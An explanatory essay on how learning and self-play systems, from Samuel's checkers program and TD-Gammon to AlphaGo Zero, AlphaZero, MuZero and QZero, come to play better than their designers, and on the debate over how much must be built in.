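# How learning and artificial evolution take machines beyond what their designers specified

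## Can a machine do more than its designer put into it?

Programmers usually tell a computer how to do a task, step by step. In machine learning and artificial evolution, people instead give the program a goal and a way of improving, and the program finds a solution through its own trials. Programs built this way now play games, write code and control robots by methods their makers could not have written down. People have asked for nearly as long as computers have existed whether such a program exceeds its designer or only carries out, at great speed, what the designer put there.

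Two people who knew the early machines well gave opposite answers in the journal *Science* in 1960. The first was Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He warned that this could make them dangerous, especially if people chose the machines' goals badly. His main evidence came from checkers, where he wrote that a learning program could play markedly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

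Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, disagreed with Wiener in a reply published four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his argument. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) still wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

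The two men agreed about what the program had done. Samuel (1959) had himself reported, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the author of its program after only 8 or 10 hours of machine time. So they must have disagreed about something else, and looking at how the program worked helps show what.

### How Samuel's program learned

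The program chose its moves by tree search. It worked out its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its replies to those, and so on, looking at least three moves ahead in the opening and never more than twenty. It then scored the position at the end of each sequence and worked backwards, assuming that it would take the highest-scoring branch on its own turns and that its opponent would take the lowest-scoring one. It played the first move of the sequence that came out best.

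Everything hung on the score, because the search rarely reached the end of the game. Samuel used a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number measuring a feature of the board, such as how many squares a side can move to, how many of its pieces hold the centre, or whether it still guards its back row. Each w is the weight given to the corresponding feature. Samuel wrote 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify which features mattered, how much, or whether each was good or bad to have.

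The program learned by adjusting the weights. After each move, it compared the score it had recorded for the board one move earlier with the score it obtained by looking ahead from the current board. The later score was based on positions further into the game, so Samuel treated it as more trustworthy and used the difference, which he called delta, to correct the earlier one. If delta was positive, the features that had raised the earlier score needed more weight and those that had lowered it needed less. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and set the weights from these correlations. A feature that repeatedly had the lowest correlation went to the back of a reserve list, and the feature at the front replaced it.

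Much of the practice was self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. One player, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to move it on when it was stuck on poor weights.

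In a first series of 28 games, Samuel's program played extremely poorly for the first seven. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end Samuel reported that it was described as "a better-than-average player". Its learning was erratic, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at some point. A revised version was much steadier, and after 42 games its largest adjustable weight belonged to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. Samuel had defined that feature, but he had not decided that it should carry the most weight.

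The program's style was not his either, and it never learned to play conventionally. Its openings were weak, its middle game was good, and after 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

Later accounts made the program sound much stronger than it was. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey had no tournament results to justify that description, and both sides blundered in the ending. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that an improved version still could not outplay masters. The right claim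 is therefore the fairly modest one that the program played better than its author, which is enough for the argument with Wiener.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's child machine

Samuel's position had a long history. In an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that the machine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". By the middle of the twentieth century this had become a stock remark at computing conferences, where people usually added that a computer also does other things when it goes wrong. Good (1962) thought the remark was becoming less convincing now that programs played checkers and proved elementary theorems.

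The mathematician Alan Turing gave the best-known answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first pointed out that Lovelace had described the machines she knew, which settles little about machines in general. He then considered the version of her objection that says a machine can never surprise anyone, and replied that machines often surprised him. He attributed the contrary view to the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People who assume this see no value in merely working out consequences, but doing so can take years, and the result can surprise the person who supplied the premises.

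Turing also proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years if they never threw anything away, and he wanted a faster method. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, try to teach it, build another, and keep whichever learned better. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a chance mutation.

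Turing suggested teaching a child machine partly through rewards and punishments, so that it would become more likely to repeat behaviour that led up to a reward and less likely to repeat behaviour that led up to a punishment. He tried this on a small child machine and taught it a few things, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also expected the teacher of such a machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

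### The goal, the procedure and the solution

Most of the disagreement between Wiener and Samuel disappears once we separate three things that a designer may specify: the goal, the procedure for improving, and the solution. In a toy problem from Turing's paper, the goal is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One possible procedure is to try 51, then 52, and so on until a number meets that condition. The solution, reached on the thirty-first try, is 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81). A programmer can write code for the goal and the procedure without knowing the solution, and the number 81 appears nowhere in that code.

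In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey submitted a month after Samuel's reply, Minsky argued more generally that people can tell a computer to search for the solution to a problem they do not know how to solve, even though it does, in a sense, only what they tell it to do. They need only a way to check a proposed answer. The procedure that checks or, more generally, scores a candidate is the evaluator; it may be a game result, a set of software tests or a proof checker. With an evaluator and unlimited time, a computer could find a solution by trying every possibility. In practice this is hopeless, since a complete search of checkers involves some 10⁴⁰ move choices, and most of the ingenuity in the field goes into procedures that search less.

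Samuel specified the goal by letting the program change every weight except that of piece advantage, whose sign he fixed by hand. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. Requiring the program to include piece advantage also kept it from settling on a constant score. Delta compares the program's scores with one another, so a score that never changed would produce no errors, and a program free to choose any features might have settled on counting the squares of the board.

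Samuel also specified the procedure, which consisted of the search, the use of delta, and the games between Alpha and Beta, and none of it changed as the program learned. Turing had already explained the apparent paradox of a machine that learns while obeying fixed rules. The rules that change are lesser ones that hold only temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays in place while the laws made under it change.

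Samuel was right that the goal and the procedure came from him. Wiener was also right that the skill did not, because Samuel did not specify the weights or the play they produced. The weights were "put in" only in the sense that they followed from the code, the starting settings and the opponents' moves. In that sense, anyone who writes down the axioms of arithmetic has put in every theorem that follows from them, including those not yet proved.

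In principle, Samuel could have foreseen the result by doing the machine's work with pencil and paper. His computer, an IBM 704, took 7.5 milliseconds to score one position, so it could score up to 3.8 million in eight hours. A person scoring one a minute would need more than seven years without sleep to score as many. Wiener had conceded that people may eventually understand any machine they can build, but he worried that they would understand it too late to intervene.

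### Where the added knowledge comes from

The first source of a solution that the designer did not supply is the rules of the game, or more broadly the environment in which the system acts. The rules of checkers fit on a page, yet they determined the result of perfect play from every possible position before anyone had played. A robot's environment is the physical world, and each trial adds measurements that were not in its code.

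The evaluator is the second source, but it supplies little information. Turing observed that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than the number of signals. To learn a poem this way, the pupil would have to guess the text through yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". In checkers, a game that ends in a win, a loss or a draw conveys at most log₂3 bits, about 1.6, so 28 games convey at most about 44. Choosing 16 features out of 38 takes about 34 bits, and the program must also set their weights, so final results could not have supplied much of the information it needed.

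Most of it came from computation, the third source. Delta changed the weights about twenty times a game without anyone telling the program anything. The program looked further ahead, compared the result with its earlier evaluation, and used the difference to adjust the weights. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on AI, describes the extreme case. A machine with k bits of storage can hold only 2ᵏ different programs, so anyone who could list and test them all would find the best one. Finding it requires only computation, but for any machine of useful size, it requires far more than anyone could do.

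Part of Samuel's view still holds, because a poor starting point can limit a system however long it runs. The starting point is everything people supply before improvement begins, including the rules, goal, code, architecture, data and any pretrained model. Samuel's program could reweight and swap the features he gave it, but he found no satisfactory way for it to invent new ones. Many later learning programs also stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that decades of such disappointments had led to a dictum, the "bootstrap fallacy", that no machine can improve itself without limit. Hall thought the record supported this for the systems people had tried, but argued that it need not hold for all possible systems. How far a system can get from a given starting point has to be settled case by case, by measuring what it can reliably do on a stated task.

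### Selection and reward

Turing proposed improving a machine by selecting among variants and by rewarding behaviour. Each method has since become its own field.

Artificial evolution is repeated copying, variation and selection in a population of programs. A computer scores each program, copies the better ones with small random changes, discards most of the rest, and repeats this for many generations. The score is called fitness. Some systems have no explicit score, and in those, fitness is a program's success in being copied. The population can improve without any individual program learning during its run. For this reason, Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, called natural selection "a kind of racial learning".

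A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple curve to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, and large networks have billions of them. The designer does not have to list features such as control of the centre, because units inside the network can come to respond to features that nobody has named. Samuel knew of this approach in 1959. He thought it could lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off.

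A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. In Samuel's program, the policy was the search together with the weighted sum. Today it is usually a neural network that takes a description of the situation and gives a probability for each available action.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions and the training procedure changes its policy to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to show the system the right action. It needs only a score, which may arrive long after the action that led to it. Samuel's adjustment of weights by delta was an early case. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, uses the same basic arrangement of search, self-play and correction, with a neural network in place of Samuel's 38 features.

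## How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Samuel's arrangement had one striking success before Go. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the network started with random weights and, in the first experiments, was given only the number of checkers at each location. The network estimated how the game would end, and the program played whichever legal move led to the best estimate. After each move, the training procedure shifted earlier estimates towards the latest one, much as Samuel had done with delta. At the end of the game, it shifted them towards the actual result instead.

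TD-Gammon played its first games at random, and they lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, where people need 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games it matched Neurogammon, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert games using hand-written features. When he added those features to TD-Gammon, it improved much further. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Tournament players gave up a standard way of playing some opening rolls after the program rated another higher.

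Tesauro also gave reasons to doubt that the method would carry over to Go. Dice push a backgammon program into varied positions and help bring every game to an end. He warned that in a game without chance, a program playing itself might explore a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results." Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. TD-Gammon also began by learning simple rules, such as that exposed pieces are bad, and these were enough to beat a typical beginner. Tesauro expected such rules to help less in Go, where the value of a piece depends heavily on the pieces around it.

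In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capturing stones by surrounding them and trying to control more of the board. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built a program called AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo first trained on 30 million positions from expert human games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games.

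### From the board to a first guess

The network receives the board as 17 grids of zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it, and eight do the same for the opponent. The last grid shows whether Black or White is to move. The network needs the history because the rules forbid certain repetitions, which the current stones alone don't reveal. It needs the colour because White receives extra points for moving second.

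From this input the network computes two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for all the network's weights. The output p gives a probability for each possible move, including a pass. The output v predicts the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a v of 0.10 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. At the start of training the weights are random, so neither output is useful.

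Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every point of the board. Once the network learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can therefore detect that pattern anywhere else. The layers come in pairs called residual blocks. Each block adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to what it receives, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, counts 39 layers in the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero and 79 in the larger, plus a few for the two outputs.

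The original AlphaGo used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it also received hand-made inputs from its designers, such as how many stones a move would capture.

### How the search improves on the guess

The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the one with the highest p. The search tree grows unevenly because the program mostly explores promising moves. The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero uses v instead, so Plaat calls the name a misnomer.

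For every move it considers, the search keeps three numbers. N is how many times it has tried the move, Q is the average value of the positions it reached that way, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. Each round of search, or simulation, starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The network's p supplies the P values for the moves available there. Its v travels back along the path, updating the averages, with its sign reversed at every other step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

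Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network rated highly but the search has hardly tried. Each visit to a move reduces its bonus, and the bonus of a move the search doesn't visit rises slowly as the total number of visits grows.

Suppose that c = 1 and the search has made 63 visits. Move A has P = 0.6, N = 60 and Q = 0.10. Move B has P = 0.1, N = 3 and Q = 0.30. The other legal moves share the remaining probability so thinly that the search has not tried any of them. Since √63 is about 7.94, the scores are:

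- A: 0.10 + 0.6 × 7.94 / 61 ≈ 0.18
- B: 0.30 + 0.1 × 7.94 / 4 ≈ 0.50

The search tries B next, even though the network gave A six times the probability. If both Q values stayed the same, the search would visit B roughly 370 times before visiting A again. If B's three good results were misleading, further visits would lower its Q and the search would return to A.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. This took about 0.4 seconds, according to Singh in *A big step for AI*, a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. The search then turns the visit counts into new probabilities, π. In the example, if the Q values stayed the same, B would get about 93% of the 1,600 visits and A about 7%, so π would be 0.93 for B and 0.07 for A. In the opening, the program picks its move at random, using the probabilities in π. Later in the game, it plays the most visited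 move.

### What the network learns from a game

The same network and search play both sides. A game ends when both players pass, when one side resigns because its predicted value is too low, or when the game reaches a maximum length. The program then determines the winner and gives each position a value z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. It stores every position with its π and z as a training example.

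Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. A single game is weak evidence about a position, since a player can lose from a winning position. But over many games, the v that minimises the squared error is the average result, which is what the search needs.

The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. It is the sum of each move's π times the logarithm of its p, with the sign reversed. In the example, the network gave A 0.6 and B 0.1, while the search gave them 0.07 and 0.93, so the term is about 2.18. If the network's probabilities had matched the search's, it would have been about 0.25, the lowest possible value for those search probabilities. Training therefore raises the probability of B and lowers that of A. The next time a similar position comes up,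 the search will start with B as a serious candidate and can use its visits to explore the moves that follow.

The last term penalises large weights to keep the network from fitting too closely to chance details of particular games. Its c is unrelated to the c in the search rule.

In the schedule Plaat describes, each round of self-play produced 25,000 games, and each training step used 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. A newly trained network replaced the one generating the games only if it won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero, the more general successor described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), dropped that test and updated its network continually.

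### Why the loop can climb past a teacher

A network that learns from human games is trained to match the moves people played. It may play somewhat better than the average person in its data, because it tends not to pick up mistakes that only a few people make, but its training doesn't favor moves that good players never choose.

AlphaGo Zero's training target changes as the network improves. The search starts from the network's guess, p, and runs 1,600 simulations to look ahead. The resulting π usually selects much stronger moves than p alone. Training then brings the network's guess close to π, without the need for a search. The next search starts from this better guess, so the same number of simulations produces a still better π. This process of alternately evaluating a policy and improving it is called policy iteration.

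At first the search relies on meaningless values from the network, but the rules of Go provide correct results to learn from. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions whose winner the rules determine, and z is the actual result of the game. The network can learn from these results to judge late positions. This makes the search more reliable a few moves earlier, so accurate judgement can gradually spread back towards the opening.

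As with Samuel's program, the results of the games supplied far less information than the computation did. The winners of all 4.9 million games in a three-day run can be recorded in under 5 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. But if a game lasts about 200 moves, those games also produced nearly a billion sets of search probabilities, from some 1.6 trillion simulations.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that the search improves the policy by concentrating visits on the moves with the highest Q, which works only if the value estimates are accurate enough. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search can favour the wrong moves, and the network will then learn to play them.

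The search also needs enough simulations. In the example, B gets 3 of the first 63 visits, or about 5%. If the search had stopped there, π would have given B less than the network's original 10%, and training would have made the more promising move less likely. Gumbel MuZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, changes the search so that it provably improves on the network's policy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual for a tree search of this kind. AlphaGo Zero came without such a proof, so the evidence for its method is how well it played.

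A Go program can also teach itself without using search during training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained QZero this way from scratch. It learned directly from the results of stored self-play games and, after five months on seven graphics processors, reached a level comparable to the original AlphaGo. That is well short of AlphaGo Zero, but QZero also used far less hardware, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the lack of search.

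### An opponent of the right strength

A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so every position has z = −1 and the results cannot help the beginner tell better moves from worse ones. The result of a game between equals conveys one bit of information, whereas the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time conveys about 0.08 bits on average. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner because both improve at the same rate.

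Plaat compares this to a school curriculum that goes from easy to hard, and credits it with cutting training time from months for AlphaGo to days for AlphaGo Zero. The curriculum probably helped, but it is hard to know how much because DeepMind changed the network and the search at the same time.

Two copies of a program can share the same bad habits, so an equal opponent does not solve the problem Tesauro raised. Go has no dice, so DeepMind had to add variety. It mixed random noise into the P values at the start of each search, so the program might try any legal move, and it had the program choose its opening moves by chance. Training on the latest half million games also made the network less likely to forget how to answer styles of play it had recently abandoned. DeepMind reported that training went smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that earlier researchers had feared. But this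 took careful tuning. Plaat notes that DeepMind published its settings without always explaining them, and that groups trying to reproduce the results spent much of their time on tuning.

### What the experiments showed

DeepMind described two main training runs. The first used a network of 20 residual blocks and lasted 72 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. At the end of the run, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0.

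The second run used a 40-block network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had won 60 online games against top professionals, and won by 89 games to 11.

The Elo scale turns game results into ratings. A lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning, and a lead of 600 about 97%.

| Version | Trained on human games? | Hardware used in play | Elo rating |
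|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The four TPUs in the table, Google's own chips for neural networks, are what AlphaGo Zero needed to play a match. They have sometimes been confused with the hardware used for training, which took far more. DeepMind used 64 GPUs to adjust the network's weights, and generating the games was a much bigger job. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games add up to more than 12 years of searching. To fit that into three days, DeepMind must have run something like 1,500 searches at once.

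AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but it used a different network and search as well as learning without human games, so the score cannot show which change mattered. Some of DeepMind's other experiments help separate the effects of these changes.

One experiment compared four network designs by training each on the same set of self-play games. Two designs had separate networks for moves and values, as in AlphaGo Lee, and two combined them. Within each pair, one used ordinary convolutional layers and the other used residual blocks. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting game results. These gains are large compared with the 1,119 points that separate AlphaGo Master from AlphaGo Lee. A good part of the progress after the Seoul match therefore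 seems to have come from people designing better networks.

DeepMind also tested the trained network without its search, having it play whichever move had the highest p. Plaat puts the resulting drop in rating at around 2,000 points. That would put the network alone close to the rating of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion 5–0 with a search running on 176 GPUs. So the network had learned to play very well on its own, but the search still made it much stronger.

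DeepMind tested the value of human data most directly by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero ended up much stronger even though it remained worse at predicting the moves of human professionals.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The experiment with the second network supports this for a system that only imitates people, but it does not show whether human games hold back a system that starts with them and then moves on to self-play. AlphaGo Master was such a system, with the same network design as AlphaGo Zero and much the same training method, and it finished 327 points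 behind. But it also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made inputs and still judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end, so the human games may not explain the gap.

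## What self-taught game players were given, and what they found

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games but still built in a good deal else. Later programs had less built in. AlphaZero (2017) learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. MuZero (2019) looked ahead without using the rules, and QZero (2026) trained without looking ahead at all. Comparing these programs shows only roughly which built-in parts a strong player needs, because their makers usually changed several things at once.

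| What people supplied | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) | QZero (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 30 million positions | None | None | None | None |
| Rules | To run the game and to look ahead | To run the game and to look ahead | To run the game and to look ahead | To run the game only | To run the game only |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
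| Search | Tree search with quick playouts | Tree search | Tree search | Tree search over a learned model | None |
| Network | Two convolutional networks with hand-made inputs | One residual network | One residual network, with inputs and outputs set up for each game | Residual networks, including one that predicts what follows a move | One residual network |
| Training compute | Several months | 64 GPUs plus the self-play machines, for 3 or 40 days | 5,064 TPUs for 9 to 34 hours | 1,016 TPUs for each board game | 7 GPUs for 5 months |

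### Taking out the symmetries, the rules and the search

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning. AlphaGo Zero used this fact to turn each training position into eight, and during search it randomly rotated or reflected each position before the network evaluated it. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so DeepMind didn't have AlphaZero use it in any game, even Go. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. But AlphaZero had played 21 million training games, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero, so the extra experience may have made up for the missing symmetry.

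Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that it scaled the exploration noise to the usual number of legal moves in each game. But people still had to describe each game to the program. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network received 17 grids of numbers for Go and 119 for chess. Some of the chess grids recorded castling rights, repeated positions and moves without progress. The network's output for chess covered 4,672 possible moves, which DeepMind arranged by the square a piece leaves and the way it travels. When DeepMind tried a plain list of moves instead, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

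AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation people had refined by hand for years. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against the shogi champion Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 chips to generate its games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years. Chess programmers complained that the match gave Stockfish too little memory and an unnatural fixed minute per move. In the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2018, DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match at tournament time controls. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

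AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal replies, and to recognise when a game had ended. MuZero replaced all of this with a learned model, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain. The model has three parts:

s⁰ = h(what the program has observed)

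(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, s⁰. The function g takes such a list and an imagined move a, and returns a new list and a predicted reward r. The function f takes any of these lists and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does from a board. The search can therefore look many moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without setting up a board.

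To train the model, DeepMind took a position from a stored game and applied g to each of the next five moves played. At each step it adjusted the predicted move probabilities towards those the search had found, the predicted value towards the later result, and the predicted reward towards the one received. The numbers in s only have to be useful for predicting these quantities, so they don't have to describe the board.

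MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, with a network of 16 residual blocks instead of 20. DeepMind had trained it with searches lasting about a tenth of a second, yet its learned model still worked well in searches a hundred times longer. The same algorithm learned 57 Atari video games from the screen and beat the best previous system in 42 of them. This took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play.

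MuZero lacked the rules only inside its own look-ahead, so the common claim that it learned without them is a little too strong. A person still had to program the game. That program ran the real moves, supplied the legal moves in the current position, and reported the winner.

QZero also does without look-ahead. Its network estimates the value of every possible move directly, and the program picks moves with high estimates. Liu and Wang call it comparable to the original AlphaGo when both networks play without search. On that basis they put QZero at an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100, AlphaGo at about 2,200 and AlphaGo Zero at 3,055, while top professionals are at 3,600 to 3,800. They estimated QZero's rating from its rank on an online Go server, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Still, QZero is at the level of a strong amateur, far below superhuman play.

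It also needed help from its designers, which the phrase "from scratch" can obscure. Three attempts to start training in the ordinary way failed because the network came to give every move the same value. Liu and Wang then added a first training phase in which it learned from final results alone, and the next three attempts all worked. They adjusted the training settings frequently for two months, and gave a small bonus for winning by more points so that the program would keep competing in games whose winner was already clear.

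### How blank was the slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats a system's abilities as the product of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge, and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero had plenty of all three. Its designers gave it tree search, the rules, the shape of the board, the symmetries, and convolutional layers. Ten of the paper's seventeen authors had worked on the previous AlphaGo, and one was the European champion Fan Hui.

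Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with a program DeepMind had published in 2015, which learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. The Atari program was closer to a blank slate, since it was given no game rules and no tree search. Marcus suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried it on Go, failed, and not said so. But he reasonably inferred that AlphaGo Zero was better at Go partly because more was built into it, and he took it to illustrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with."

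Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", referring to search and learning. He argued that researchers like to build in what they know about a problem. This is satisfying and helps at first, but the program then stops improving, and a simpler one that can use more computing power overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

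So both men could cite AlphaGo Zero in support of their views. Marcus counted its tree search as innate machinery, while Sutton counted tree search among the general methods that win once people stop adding knowledge. Sutton also mentioned convolution approvingly, as one of the few assumptions that modern networks retain. Their disagreement is about what to build in next. Marcus proposed adding representations of objects, causes, places and other things that infants seem to grasp early, whereas Sutton would leave the system to discover such things itself.

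The later programs test part of this. Marcus thought it indisputable that DeepMind would be unlikely to do as well if it took out more of the built-in knowledge. AlphaZero had already done without the symmetries, and within two years MuZero was searching without the rules and playing no worse. Marcus had also expected that one system for both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero handled both with the same rule-free tree search. Knowledge about the particular game has been the easiest built-in part to remove.

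The general machinery has been much harder to do without. All five programs in the table use convolution, and the only one without search is far weaker than the others. The difference in hardware makes that comparison less reliable, but Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a more controlled test on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They replaced MuZero's search-based training with a search-free method of the same family as QZero's, while keeping the network's size and the amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

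Built-in knowledge can also save a great deal of computation, so Marcus's advice was good for anyone without thousands of chips. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a free Go program that follows AlphaZero's method. It reports that KataGo surpassed a well-known copy of AlphaZero after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about one-fiftieth of the computation. Much of the saving came from general improvements to the training, but some came from giving the network information about Go, such as which stones an opponent could chase down and capture.

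Marcus was right that none of these programs was a blank slate. But results since 2017 support Sutton's view of what designers can leave out, provided there is enough computation.

### The current bets

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI as a whole should return to this way of learning. They wrote that imitating people cannot by itself take AI beyond what people know, and that good human data is running short. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from measurable consequences in the world instead of from people's judgements of their answers.

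Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. That was the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Four of the six co-founders the company added by September had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

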